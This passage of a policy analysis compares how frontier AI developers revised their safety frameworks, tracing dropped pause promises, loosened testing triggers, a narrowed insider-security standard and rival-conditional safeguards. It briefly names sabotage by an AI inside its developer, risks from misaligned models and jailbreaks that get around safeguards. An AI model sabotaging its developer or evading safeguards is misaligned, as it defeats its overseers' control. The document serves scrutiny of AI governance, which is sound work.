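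The drawback is that an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a pass mark. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the argument is good enough and share their decision with the board before going ahead. Under the 2023 policy, if a model triggered a test that staff thought was too cautious, Anthropic had to write a new test and amend the published policy, with the board's approval, before training could resume. That was cumbersome, but it would have left a public record each time the company overruled its own test.

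### The promise to write the next tests in advance

In 2023 Anthropic also promised to define its ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to follow the same order for later levels. Staff would therefore have to decide which warning signs to look for before they had a model that might show them, and before the company had a commercial reason to prefer one answer.

Anthropic removed this promise in version 2.0. It wrote instead that it was working on the thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards, and that it would assess any model needing ASL-3 safeguards against those thresholds before deploying it. This moved the deadline from training to deployment. Anthropic also no longer promised evaluations that would show whether a model had a dangerous ability, only thresholds describing that ability.

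None of the eleven items in that version's changelog mentions the dropped promise, though a careful reader might have guessed it from the item on replacing preset tests. At least one person, a commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, suspected that Anthropic had "removed the requirement to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model", but put a question mark after it.

Anthropic first acknowledged the change in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025, one version and more than five months after the text had changed. In the changelog, the company explained clearly that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous abilities do not naturally come grouped in levels. It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

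Anthropic's reason for abandoning levels makes sense. In version 2.1, the "AI R&D-4" threshold requires only ASL-3 security, so the threshold and security numbers had already stopped matching. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic also gave up the useful part of its promise. It could still have published the tests for each threshold before training a model that might reach it.

Most of the public argument came with the release of Claude Opus 4. Obsolete reported that Anthropic was treating the model as ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed evaluations for warning signs, which were still missing.

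Both were right. Anthropic had not ignored the next level, since it had published higher thresholds and announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections. But outsiders couldn't tell from the policy in advance which test results would have led Anthropic to conclude that those protections were needed.

Obsolete also had to clarify its account of the disclosure. Anthropic's web page did not explicitly flag the removal, but it linked to a redline that discussed it. Obsolete's journalist at first overlooked this disclosure, even while writing about that promise. The redline was probably the one for version 2.2, since Zhu lists none for version 2.1, and it would have reproduced the older changelog entries.

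### Periodic reports replace the 4x trigger

In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced these assessments with Risk Reports every three to six months. Anthropic described the new schedule in its announcement, but Zhu found no statement that it had removed the 4x trigger, so Zhu counts the change as partially announced.

The 4x trigger would have mattered more as AI progress sped up. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that the computing power behind leading models had grown 4.2x a year since about 2018, while algorithms had become 2.8x more efficient each year. Together these make about 12x a year. At that pace a fourfold rise takes nearly seven months, so the six-month rule would usually have triggered first. If progress ran twice as fast, the rise would take less than three and a half months, and the old policy would have required more frequent assessments. The new policy still lets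 Anthropic wait six months between reports. METR found a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic in the year to October 2026.

Anthropic has kept a looser trigger. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It does the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic decides what is significant, and therefore when the 30 days start. However, it now publishes the full reports with redactions, whereas under version 2.0 it promised the public only summaries.

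Anthropic has also adjusted which models a Risk Report must cover. In version 3.1 it changed the comparison used to decide whether a report must include an internal model. Zhu found this edit only in the redline, and Anthropic did not explain whether the new comparison would bring in more models or fewer. In version 3.4 it allowed a report's coverage to stop up to 30 days before publication, so the newest models may not be covered until the next report. Anthropic explained in the changelog that this change meant staff would no longer have to add very recent developments at short notice.

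The announcement of version 3.0 omitted another change. Anthropic had promised to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards but that it did not yet understand well enough to set thresholds for. The only entry was cyber operations, such as automating sophisticated and destructive attacks. It had also promised to consult experts, test models for this ability before or after release, and document any notable results. Zhu found no equivalent list in version 3.0 and no mention of its removal in the company's long account of the revision.

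Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite, as GovAI summarises it, was that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. That doesn't explain the removal of the list, because keeping one would hardly put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 covers cyberattacks. Anthropic may well still test its models for cyberattack capabilities, but its framework no longer includes a specific promise to do so.

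| Rule | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to assess | Every 4x rise in effective compute, and every three months | After a 4x rise or six months of later improvements | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for significant jumps |
| Effort to draw out abilities | Whatever less than 1% of the training cost can add | Enough to match realistic attackers | "Significant effort" to investigate the risk |
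| Margin below the dangerous level | 6x | No fixed margin, but informal forecasts | None stated |
| Basis for the decision | Preset tests | A case that the model is far enough below the threshold | A broader analysis of risks and benefits |

In version 3.4, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This accurately describes the state of the science, but it is nearly the opposite of the 2023 promise to define the next tests in advance.

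### Who does the testing

OpenAI loosened its commitment to outside testing. Its 2023 framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases, so that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do something dangerous) and other tests could go deeper. In the April 2025 version, Zhu found only a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI did not mention the change in its twelve-item changelog or its announcement. The change doesn't show that OpenAI gave outsiders less access in practice, but the company can now turn away an outside researcher or a government tester without breaking a commitment.

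Under a footnote in the same version, if a model is below the High threshold, OpenAI will ordinarily not require additional safety measures for versions it makes by distillation (using the original to train a smaller model), fine-tuning or quantisation (compression). Zhu classes this as a weakening, and the changelog again omits it. The rule makes sense for compressed models, since compression rarely makes a model more capable. But developers often use fine-tuning to add skills, and a small improvement might be enough to take a model just below the threshold across it. The footnote covers safety measures, not tests, but a company that expects to need no new safeguards has less reason to test again.

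xAI changed its rules on outside testers too. In February 2025 it committed to external red-team testing of its safeguards. By August it had replaced this with a weaker commitment that changed who would do the testing. It did not announce this change either.

Anthropic has given outsiders a larger role in its written policy, though mostly as reviewers. In version 2.0 it promised only to take external evaluations into account "when available". In the discussion of that version, an Anthropic employee argued that no third party could yet carry out a proper audit. A commenter from METR replied that METR was limited more by companies' willingness to share access and information than by its own capacity.

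Under version 3.4, outside reviewers of a Risk Report see it without most of the redactions. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms, except for confidential details. In version 3.2, Anthropic had also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy changes, request a review and approve the reviewers. It announced this strengthening plainly. But reviewers mostly judge tests that Anthropic chose and ran, which is less independent than testing the model themselves.

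### From "will" to "may", and from numbers to criteria

A company can also weaken a rule about what happens after a test. Google DeepMind uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable, and red-teaming can reveal flaws in them. In version 2.0 of its framework, the company wrote that the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming". In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". If testers now find a way around a safeguard, staff decide whether the safety case needs to change.

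Google DeepMind also shortened its description of monitoring after release. Version 2.0 listed the evidence this monitoring would draw on, while version 3.0 has only the phrase "post-market monitoring". Zhu found 17 weakened commitments in this revision and concluded that the company had not fully announced any of them.

Naver's first framework had a schedule much like Anthropic's. The company aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. The 2024 version is public only as an English summary, so the comparison is rougher than for the other companies. In July 2026 Naver replaced this schedule with an impact assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards. It said in a press release that separate criteria for context, use case and impact would replace "a single performance-based criterion".

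Zhu counts the whole change as announced, which seems slightly generous. The line in the press release covers the sixfold trigger but not the removal of the quarterly goal.

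## How required safeguards were loosened or made conditional

In 2023, Anthropic promised to hold back any model that reached a capability threshold until the required safeguards were ready. Since then, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each loosened their requirements for responding to a dangerous result, or made those requirements depend on how their rivals behave. They announced some of the largest changes, including the end of Anthropic's promise to pause, but left others out of their changelogs.

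### From "pause" to "act promptly"

Anthropic's first policy required certain security measures before the company trained a model at a given safety level, and further protections before anyone used the model. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy.

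In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced the general promise. Zhu matches that promise to a passage about models that need ASL-3 safeguards the company can't put in place immediately. In that case, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

Under the full procedure in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were quicker to set up but gave the same level of assurance. These measures might include blocking some of the model's answers, handing dangerous subjects to a weaker model, or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, for a security problem, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was ready.

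After 2024, Anthropic still had a promise to pause training, but it had given up the general rule that missing safeguards mean waiting. If a new model needed filters against weapons questions and they would take two months to build, the 2023 promise would delay the release until they were ready. The 2024 text covers "any scenario" in which the safeguards aren't ready, so Anthropic could apparently release the model if it blocked all answers on the dangerous subjects in the meantime.

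The temporary measures had to protect people equally well, so on paper this was only a slight loosening. But two executives decided whether the measures met that standard, and they only had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic added that withdrawing a model or deleting weights "should rarely be necessary".

None of the eleven items in the version 2.0 changelog mentions the new wording, and Zhu counts the change as silent. The changelog's opening sentence was also misleading. In it, Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, so a reader would naturally have assumed that the promise to pause was intact.

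In the same changelog, Anthropic did disclose that it had dropped a promise to protect its ASL-2 models against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy on a model's outputs. It listed the change under a heading about "clarified" threat models, but the item made clear that the promise had been removed.

Anthropic also broadened a footnote about rivals in 2024. GovAI found that the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. This made every required safeguard conditional in principle, but Anthropic didn't include the change in its changelog items either.

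### What Anthropic removed in 2026

Anthropic ended its unilateral promise to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes about the industry-wide measures in the policy's introduction that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference is clearest at the higher thresholds. In the table, SL4 is a security level defined by the research organisation RAND, meant to stop states from stealing model weights.

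| Threshold | Safeguards in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with novel weapons | ASL-4 protections expected, but not yet defined | ASL-3 protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers | Protection against well-resourced attackers, probably around SL4 |
| Dramatic acceleration of AI research | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a case that risks from misaligned models are acceptable | Ambitious security research, monitoring of AI development, alignment tests and Risk Reports | A strong argument that states, insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause catastrophe |

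Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but, as GovAI points out, weakened its commitment to add stronger ones for more dangerous future models.

Anthropic explained its reasons at length when it announced version 3.0, writing that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu counts the removal of the training pause as announced. Zhu first coded the removal of the promise to delete weights as partially announced, because Anthropic had described hard commitments in general but not this one, and later recoded it as announced.

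Those codes give slightly too much credit. The word "pause" doesn't appear in the announcement, so readers had to infer that Anthropic had dropped a promise it once called the most notable part of its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gave the plainest description. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change. But he was writing in a personal capacity, and under Zhu's rules, a company gets no credit for that.

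### The pauses that remain

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
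- **Every competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good overall.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor has, if Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so. It kept the appendix in version 3.1, in April.

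Neither promise to delay covers the situation Anthropic is most worried about. If two competitors have highly capable models with strong safeguards and a third has one without them, Anthropic can continue, because it isn't alone in the lead and not all its competitors are careful.

Version 2.0 required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous if it couldn't show otherwise, but a delay under the appendix requires clear or strong evidence about other companies' models and safeguards, which those companies may keep secret. Anthropic accepts that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its best judgement.

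Any rise in the threshold for automated AI research also delays when either promise could apply. Anthropic can still pause at any time, but GovAI notes that it is unclear whether the company would do so even if it failed to meet the commitments that don't depend on what its rivals do.

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument is about collective action. Under the old policy, it had to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. But society faces the combined risk from all developers. If one careful company stops while others continue, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

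In the announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons why this had become a practical problem. One was that tests were giving unclear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends.

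Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company to provide. RAND describes its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Karnofsky's argument draws more on his experience working under the old policy. He had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that was very costly to the company and, in his view, of little benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made any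 unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure before that happened.

Karnofsky also thinks the old policy was a poor way to motivate people. Anthropic's work on resisting jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, went well because the goal was difficult but within reach, and the policy gave the many departments involved a reason to cooperate. To prepare for ASL-4, however, staff could either try projects that would probably fail or make ordinary improvements and hope that the higher requirements wouldn't apply soon. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect the model's weights from state hackers by then without something close to a pause, possibly for years.

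Karnofsky doubts that a pause by Anthropic could have persuaded everyone else to slow down. He thinks some companies just behind the leaders would have seen it as an opportunity, and with the evidence so unclear, the public might have thought Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He doesn't rule out that a pause might one day be the best way to warn people, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

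The point about pressure is convincing, but it applies to any rule with a burdensome consequence. One solution is to remove the consequence. Another is to keep it and let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's determination in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research fits Karnofsky's prediction that honesty would become easier. Under version 2.2, crossing the corresponding threshold would have required at least ASL-4 security. Under the newer policy, admitting that the threshold has been met has much milder consequences. But Anthropic made the statement in a share prospectus, where it had separate reasons to tell investors about risks, so this one case can't show whether the prediction was right.

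### How binding was the promise?

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, viewed version 3.0 rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind if it ever had to do so. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third choice because they already thought a pause was unlikely.

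GovAI still had serious concerns. It argued that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. It also argued that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, while a Risk Report that admits high risk and justifies the release anyway won't get the same reaction. Other companies might weaken their own policies without adopting the Roadmap and Risk Reports that Anthropic offered in exchange. GovAI also thought Anthropic could have promised more with little downside, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability. If only regulation can solve the problem, GovAI argued, Anthropic should push for it harder.

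Other critics cared more about whether Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz described the company as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. He also pointed out that Karnofsky, who called specific commitments a mistake, hadn't worked at Anthropic when it made them.

Karnofsky replies, in effect, that readers took the policy as more binding than it was, because Anthropic could always revise it and the escape clause was in the text. He accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disputed this account, saying that Anthropic employees had told them in almost every conversation on the subject that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it. Another reply noted that Karnofsky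 had himself written a report in favour of if-then commitments.

The documents mostly support the critics here. Anthropic did write in 2023 that following its safety levels "implies" a commitment to pause, but two pages later it stated directly that "we commit to pause training" before a model outgrew its security. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic also said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally". The escape clause then covered only an extreme emergency, and Anthropic widened it a year later without listing the change. The promise was therefore firmer at the start than Karnofsky's word "implied" suggests, and Anthropic had already weakened it before explaining its removal.

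Anthropic may have been right to change the policy, but people can accept the collective action argument and still trust the next set of promises less. Karnofsky wants readers to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. That is partly fair, but a promise to pause is useful mainly because it is hard to drop when keeping it becomes a burden.

### An amendment eight days before Claude Opus 4

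Anthropic clearly announced another loosened safeguard, but too late for outsiders to do much about it. Its ASL-3 security standard requires strong protection against theft of a model's weights. On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic loosened the standard by changing which of its employees it covers. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 protections.

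The main text of the standard still named "internal employees" among the possible thieves. The change was in a footnote.

| Part of the footnote | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the controls must reduce | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders the standard leaves out | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
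| Who is a sophisticated insider | No definition | Someone with lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access |

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" by access, regardless of skill, although the term suggests a trained spy. The definition even includes employees who have no access yet but can request it. The standard in Anthropic's March policy would have covered most of these people unless a foreign state had recruited them.

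Anthropic published a redline and gave its reasons in the changelog. At the threshold for help with known weapons, it was worried about many people using an unprotected model, which it expected to happen through a jailbreak rather than theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights therefore made little difference to this risk. At the lower threshold for automated research, Anthropic saw the main danger as sabotage by the AI inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

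The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected the day after the release. He didn't think the change was necessarily small, because nobody outside the company knew how many employees could access these systems. If "systems that process model weights" included everything except a tightly restricted interface, the exemption might cover a large share of the technical staff.

The change could also weaken protection against outsiders. The standard still covered criminal groups, but hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't secure against its own employees may not be secure against a criminal with a stolen login. Greenblatt added that staff can easily judge security by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. If the standard no longer covers theft by staff, they lose a simple way to notice and report a problem.

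He also disagreed with both of Anthropic's reasons. Thieves might want a valuable model for other purposes, and once it had spread, people could use it for weapons. At the research threshold, a stolen model that can do a junior researcher's job could speed up AI development at a less careful company. ASL-3 security also has to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, not just for one that has barely reached ASL-3.

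Greenblatt worried most about the timing. He thought Anthropic might have changed the standard because its security didn't meet the old one, in which case it might have been breaking its own policy for a while. He also listed innocent explanations, such as that the company had met the old standard temporarily with measures too expensive to keep. But he argued that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for it. He also thought the immediate danger was fairly low, gave Anthropic credit for publishing its changes, and considered other companies' policies mostly worse.

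Karnofsky later recalled that, before the change, people at Anthropic disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought that even skilled technical employees with permission to use the weights should be unable to steal them, while others had a lower standard in mind. He considered the stricter version unrealistic in the time available. His account makes it more likely that the amendment settled a real disagreement in favour of the standard the company could meet, but it doesn't show that Anthropic broke its policy.

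One reader defended late changes, arguing that a company learns more about a risk as it gets closer and may honestly conclude that it needs less protection than it had planned. Greenblatt answered that companies publish safety policies partly so that others can comment before the rules matter. If a company weakens a rule just before it applies, nobody has time to respond. He thought a late change should count against the company unless it gave a good explanation for the timing, which Anthropic hadn't done.

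Zhu's measure doesn't account for how much notice a company gives before a change. Because Anthropic published a redline, the amendment counts as fully disclosed, as it would have if published a year earlier. Anthropic had promised only to update the public text before a change took effect. Eight days' notice kept that promise but left too little time for anyone to persuade the company to reconsider.

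### Meta's release rule

In April 2026, Meta made a large change to its release rule for models that reached its High threshold. It described the change clearly in one line of its changelog, which Zhu quotes: 'changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."'

The change is smaller than those two labels suggest. Even under the old rule, Meta could presumably release a model once staff had reduced its risk to moderate. Under the new rule, Meta may deploy a model only after putting safeguards in place and confirming that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If the model tests as High before the safeguards are added, Meta also needs strong additional evidence that the safeguards will withstand deliberate attacks.

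Zhu counts the change as a weakening but flags it as mixed because the rule about evidence is stricter than before. Meta's default response to a dangerous test result used to be to keep the model inside the company, but now it is to look for safeguards good enough to release it. Meta's own staff are likely to face commercial pressure to find those safeguards sufficient.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

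Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released in April 2025, loosened the safeguard rules in two places. Its changelog noted that OpenAI might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. The changelog omitted a footnote under which distilled, fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safeguards.

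The clause about rivals is more controversial than the footnote, so OpenAI can't have left out the footnote merely because it was more embarrassing. But the footnote probably matters more often, because developers routinely produce smaller and specialised versions of their models, while the clause applies only if a rival does something unusual.

Google DeepMind added its own clause about rivals in version 3.0, in September 2025, which lets it consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Zhu found no such provision in version 2.0 and counts the addition as a weakening. Zhu also judged that Google DeepMind did not fully announce any of the changes that weakened its commitments in that revision, including this one.

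Clauses like these can lower the required safeguards without changing the capability threshold. They do this by having the company consider, after a model crosses the threshold, both how dangerous the world will be with the model in it and how much of that danger the model adds. Economists would call the added danger marginal risk.

Suppose three companies have equally capable models that could help someone carry out a biological attack. Each company has promised to add no more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack. The figures below are invented, but they reflect that an attacker needs only one unprotected model.

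| Companies without safeguards | Yearly chance of an attack | Added by the latest company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | – |
| One | 3.0% | 2.5 points |
| Two | 3.2% | 0.2 points |
| Three | 3.3% | 0.1 points |

The first company to drop its safeguards breaks the promise, but the other two can then drop theirs and stay well within the limit. All three models are still above the same capability threshold, and its wording has not changed.

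The effect is also hard to reverse. If the first company restores its safeguards, the chance of an attack falls only to 3.2%, because the other two models are still unprotected. Each of the other two companies can then correctly argue that its own model adds very little to the risk while the other's remains unprotected. The chance returns to 0.5% only if all three companies have their safeguards in place.

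The same numbers give some support to Anthropic's collective action argument. When two rivals have already dropped their safeguards, a company that keeps its own reduces risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, possibly at great expense. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, which is the outcome Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

In a 2023 footnote, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' language models when measuring how much risk its own models added, "to avoid a 'race to the bottom'". This meant that a dangerous model elsewhere didn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. By 2026, Anthropic was using the fear of a race to the bottom to argue for commitments that depend on what competitors do.

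Version 3.0 puts some conditions on the marginal risk argument. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If it relies on the argument when industry-wide risk is high, its Risk Report must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic can still accept weaker safeguards under these rules, but it is harder to do so without telling anyone.

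## Replaced files, withdrawn versions and relocated commitments

All the changes described so far came with a new version of a framework, so readers knew there was something to compare. Someone who only compares version numbers would miss other cases. Companies have also replaced files without changing the version number, listed changes to a policy whose older texts outsiders could no longer find, and moved commitments into other documents.

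### Nine files with old labels

Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a framework file with a changed one but kept the same address or version label. People who downloaded the framework before and after the change would have had different documents with the same name.

| Framework | Date of the later copy | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Magic 1.0 | 20 Jul 2024 | New baseline scores beside a testing trigger |
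| Anthropic 2.0 | 1 Nov 2024 | A link to version 1.0 in the changelog |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 13 Feb 2025 | The spelling of a contributor's surname |
| Microsoft 1 | 26 Feb 2025 | Broken text, such as "thresh" for "threshold" |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 28 Mar 2025 | A new page recording a corrected link |
| Meta 1.1 | 28 Mar 2025 | The framework's scope and the trigger for withholding a model, plus smaller edits |
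| Anthropic 2.1 | 2 Apr 2025 | The contents page, which no longer listed the changelog |
| OpenAI 2 | 11 Jun 2025 | Punctuation and a duplicated passage |
| xAI, August 2025 | 22 Aug 2025 | "AISI" deleted from a list of organisations |

Most of the replacements are harmless corrections. Google DeepMind, for example, added a page to say that it had fixed a link. Zhu writes in the main text that two of the nine replacements are material, but the paper's full table shows two material passages in a single file, Meta's.

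xAI's deletion isn't material under Zhu's rules, though it is still interesting. Two days after publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI removed "AISI", probably the British government's AI Security Institute, from the organisations with which it had identified topics for its biological weapons filters. The sentence described past work, so xAI didn't weaken any promise by changing it. But readers of the first file would have thought that a government body had helped to choose the topics, and readers of the second would not. xAI may simply have been correcting a mistake.

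Magic's change is closer to a change in a threshold. The company used a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, as a trigger, and explained the choice by listing existing models' scores. In the replacement file, it kept the 50% trigger but listed scores for newer models, tested on problems from a different period. A reader could have estimated differently from each file how soon a model might reach the trigger.

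### Meta's two versions of 1.1

The original version 1.1 of Meta's (2025) Frontier AI Framework covered forthcoming models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Meta presented this scope as in line with the commitments it had signed in Seoul. In the March replacement, it deleted "match or", as well as "most advanced" elsewhere in the statement. Zhu reads the new text as no longer covering a model that only equals the best existing ones.

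This edit could matter more than a change to any single threshold, because a model outside the framework's scope doesn't have to meet any of its thresholds. The exclusion is also odd for Meta, which wrote in the same framework that it intended to keep releasing models openly. Suppose a rival has the most capable model but keeps its weights secret and screens what people ask it. If Meta published the weights of an equally capable model, anyone could run it without those protections. Read literally, the March text would not apply to that release, although the February text would have.

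Meta also changed the trigger for its promise not to release a model at the High threshold. In February, the promise applied if a model gave significant uplift towards "a catastrophic outcome", and in March, if it gave uplift towards "a threat scenario". Meta's threat scenarios describe how someone might use a model to cause a catastrophe. One scenario is an attack that breaks into a fully patched corporate network without human help. Each scenario covers an essential part of the route to a catastrophe, but other barriers may remain.

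The new trigger is therefore probably easier to reach, since a model could help with one part of the route without making the whole catastrophe achievable. It is also narrower in one respect, because it might not cover a model that helped people cause a catastrophe in a way that Meta hadn't listed as a scenario, which the old wording would have covered.

The table of thresholds in the February file already defined High by uplift towards a threat scenario, so Meta may simply have been correcting a sentence that didn't match the table. Zhu was reasonable to count the edit as material, because the sentence stated what Meta had promised, but the change in scope is more worrying.

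Zhu found no published account of the replacement. The replacement can also mislead people who compare later versions. Zhu's comparison of version 1.1 with version 2 uses the February wording of the release rule as the earlier text, even though Meta had replaced that wording a year before version 2 came out. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* again refers to "identified threat scenarios". Someone with only the February file and version 2 would date that change to April 2026, more than a year too late.

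Even the date of version 1.1 is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares AI companies' policies, dates it to 14 July 2025, while Zhu dates it to 3 February. The July date may only reflect a web page update, but the version number alone doesn't show which text an assessor read.

### A changelog without the earlier texts

Anthropic has a second safety policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. It published the first version on 19 December 2025, shortly before California's frontier AI law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to publish such a plan.

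The July 2026 version ends with a changelog covering four versions. When Zhu collected the documents for the September 2026 paper, the portal hosting them had only the latest text.

| Version | Date | Changes that Anthropic listed | Text available to Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 Dec 2025 | First version | No |
| 1.1 | 2 Mar 2026 | Revised risk tiers in all four risk categories, and early tiers for harmful manipulation | No |
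| 1.2 | 8 Jun 2026 | Revised thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, and minor changes in terminology | No |
| 2 | 24 Jul 2026 | Revised threshold for automated research, to match version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and minor corrections | Yes |

The March entry covers the most, with Anthropic revising its tiers of dangerous capabilities in every category less than eleven weeks after first publishing them. These tiers do the same job as capability thresholds. Anthropic said the new ones would "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Like Microsoft's line about "adjusting" its reviews, this explanation doesn't indicate whether the policy became stricter or looser.

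Suppose the December text had put a model in the second cyber tier once it could break into an ordinary company's network, and the March text had raised that threshold to shutting down a power grid. Anthropic could have used the same sentence to describe that change or its reverse. A reader could tell which had happened by comparing the two texts for a few minutes, but without both, nobody can check how many tiers changed, which ones became stricter, or whether the changelog is complete.

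Descriptions from the time give limited evidence of what changed. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) listed cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risks of sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, the list on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, also included harmful manipulation. This fits the March entry and suggests that the framework's coverage grew. But neither page gives the wording of the tiers, so they don't show where Anthropic set the thresholds.

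The March revision came six days after version 3.0 of the RSP, so Anthropic probably wanted the two documents to match. It didn't say so in that entry, although it named particular RSP versions in the June and July entries. Anthropic published redlines of those RSP versions, which partly make up for the missing June and July texts, but readers have to assume that it made the same edits in both documents.

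Anthropic changed the RSP's threshold for automated AI research on 2 April but did not list a change to the corresponding threshold in its compliance framework until 8 June. For more than two months, the definition in its voluntary policy may have differed from the one in its legal policy. Someone assessing a model from that period would need version 1.1 of the compliance framework to know which definition applied under it.

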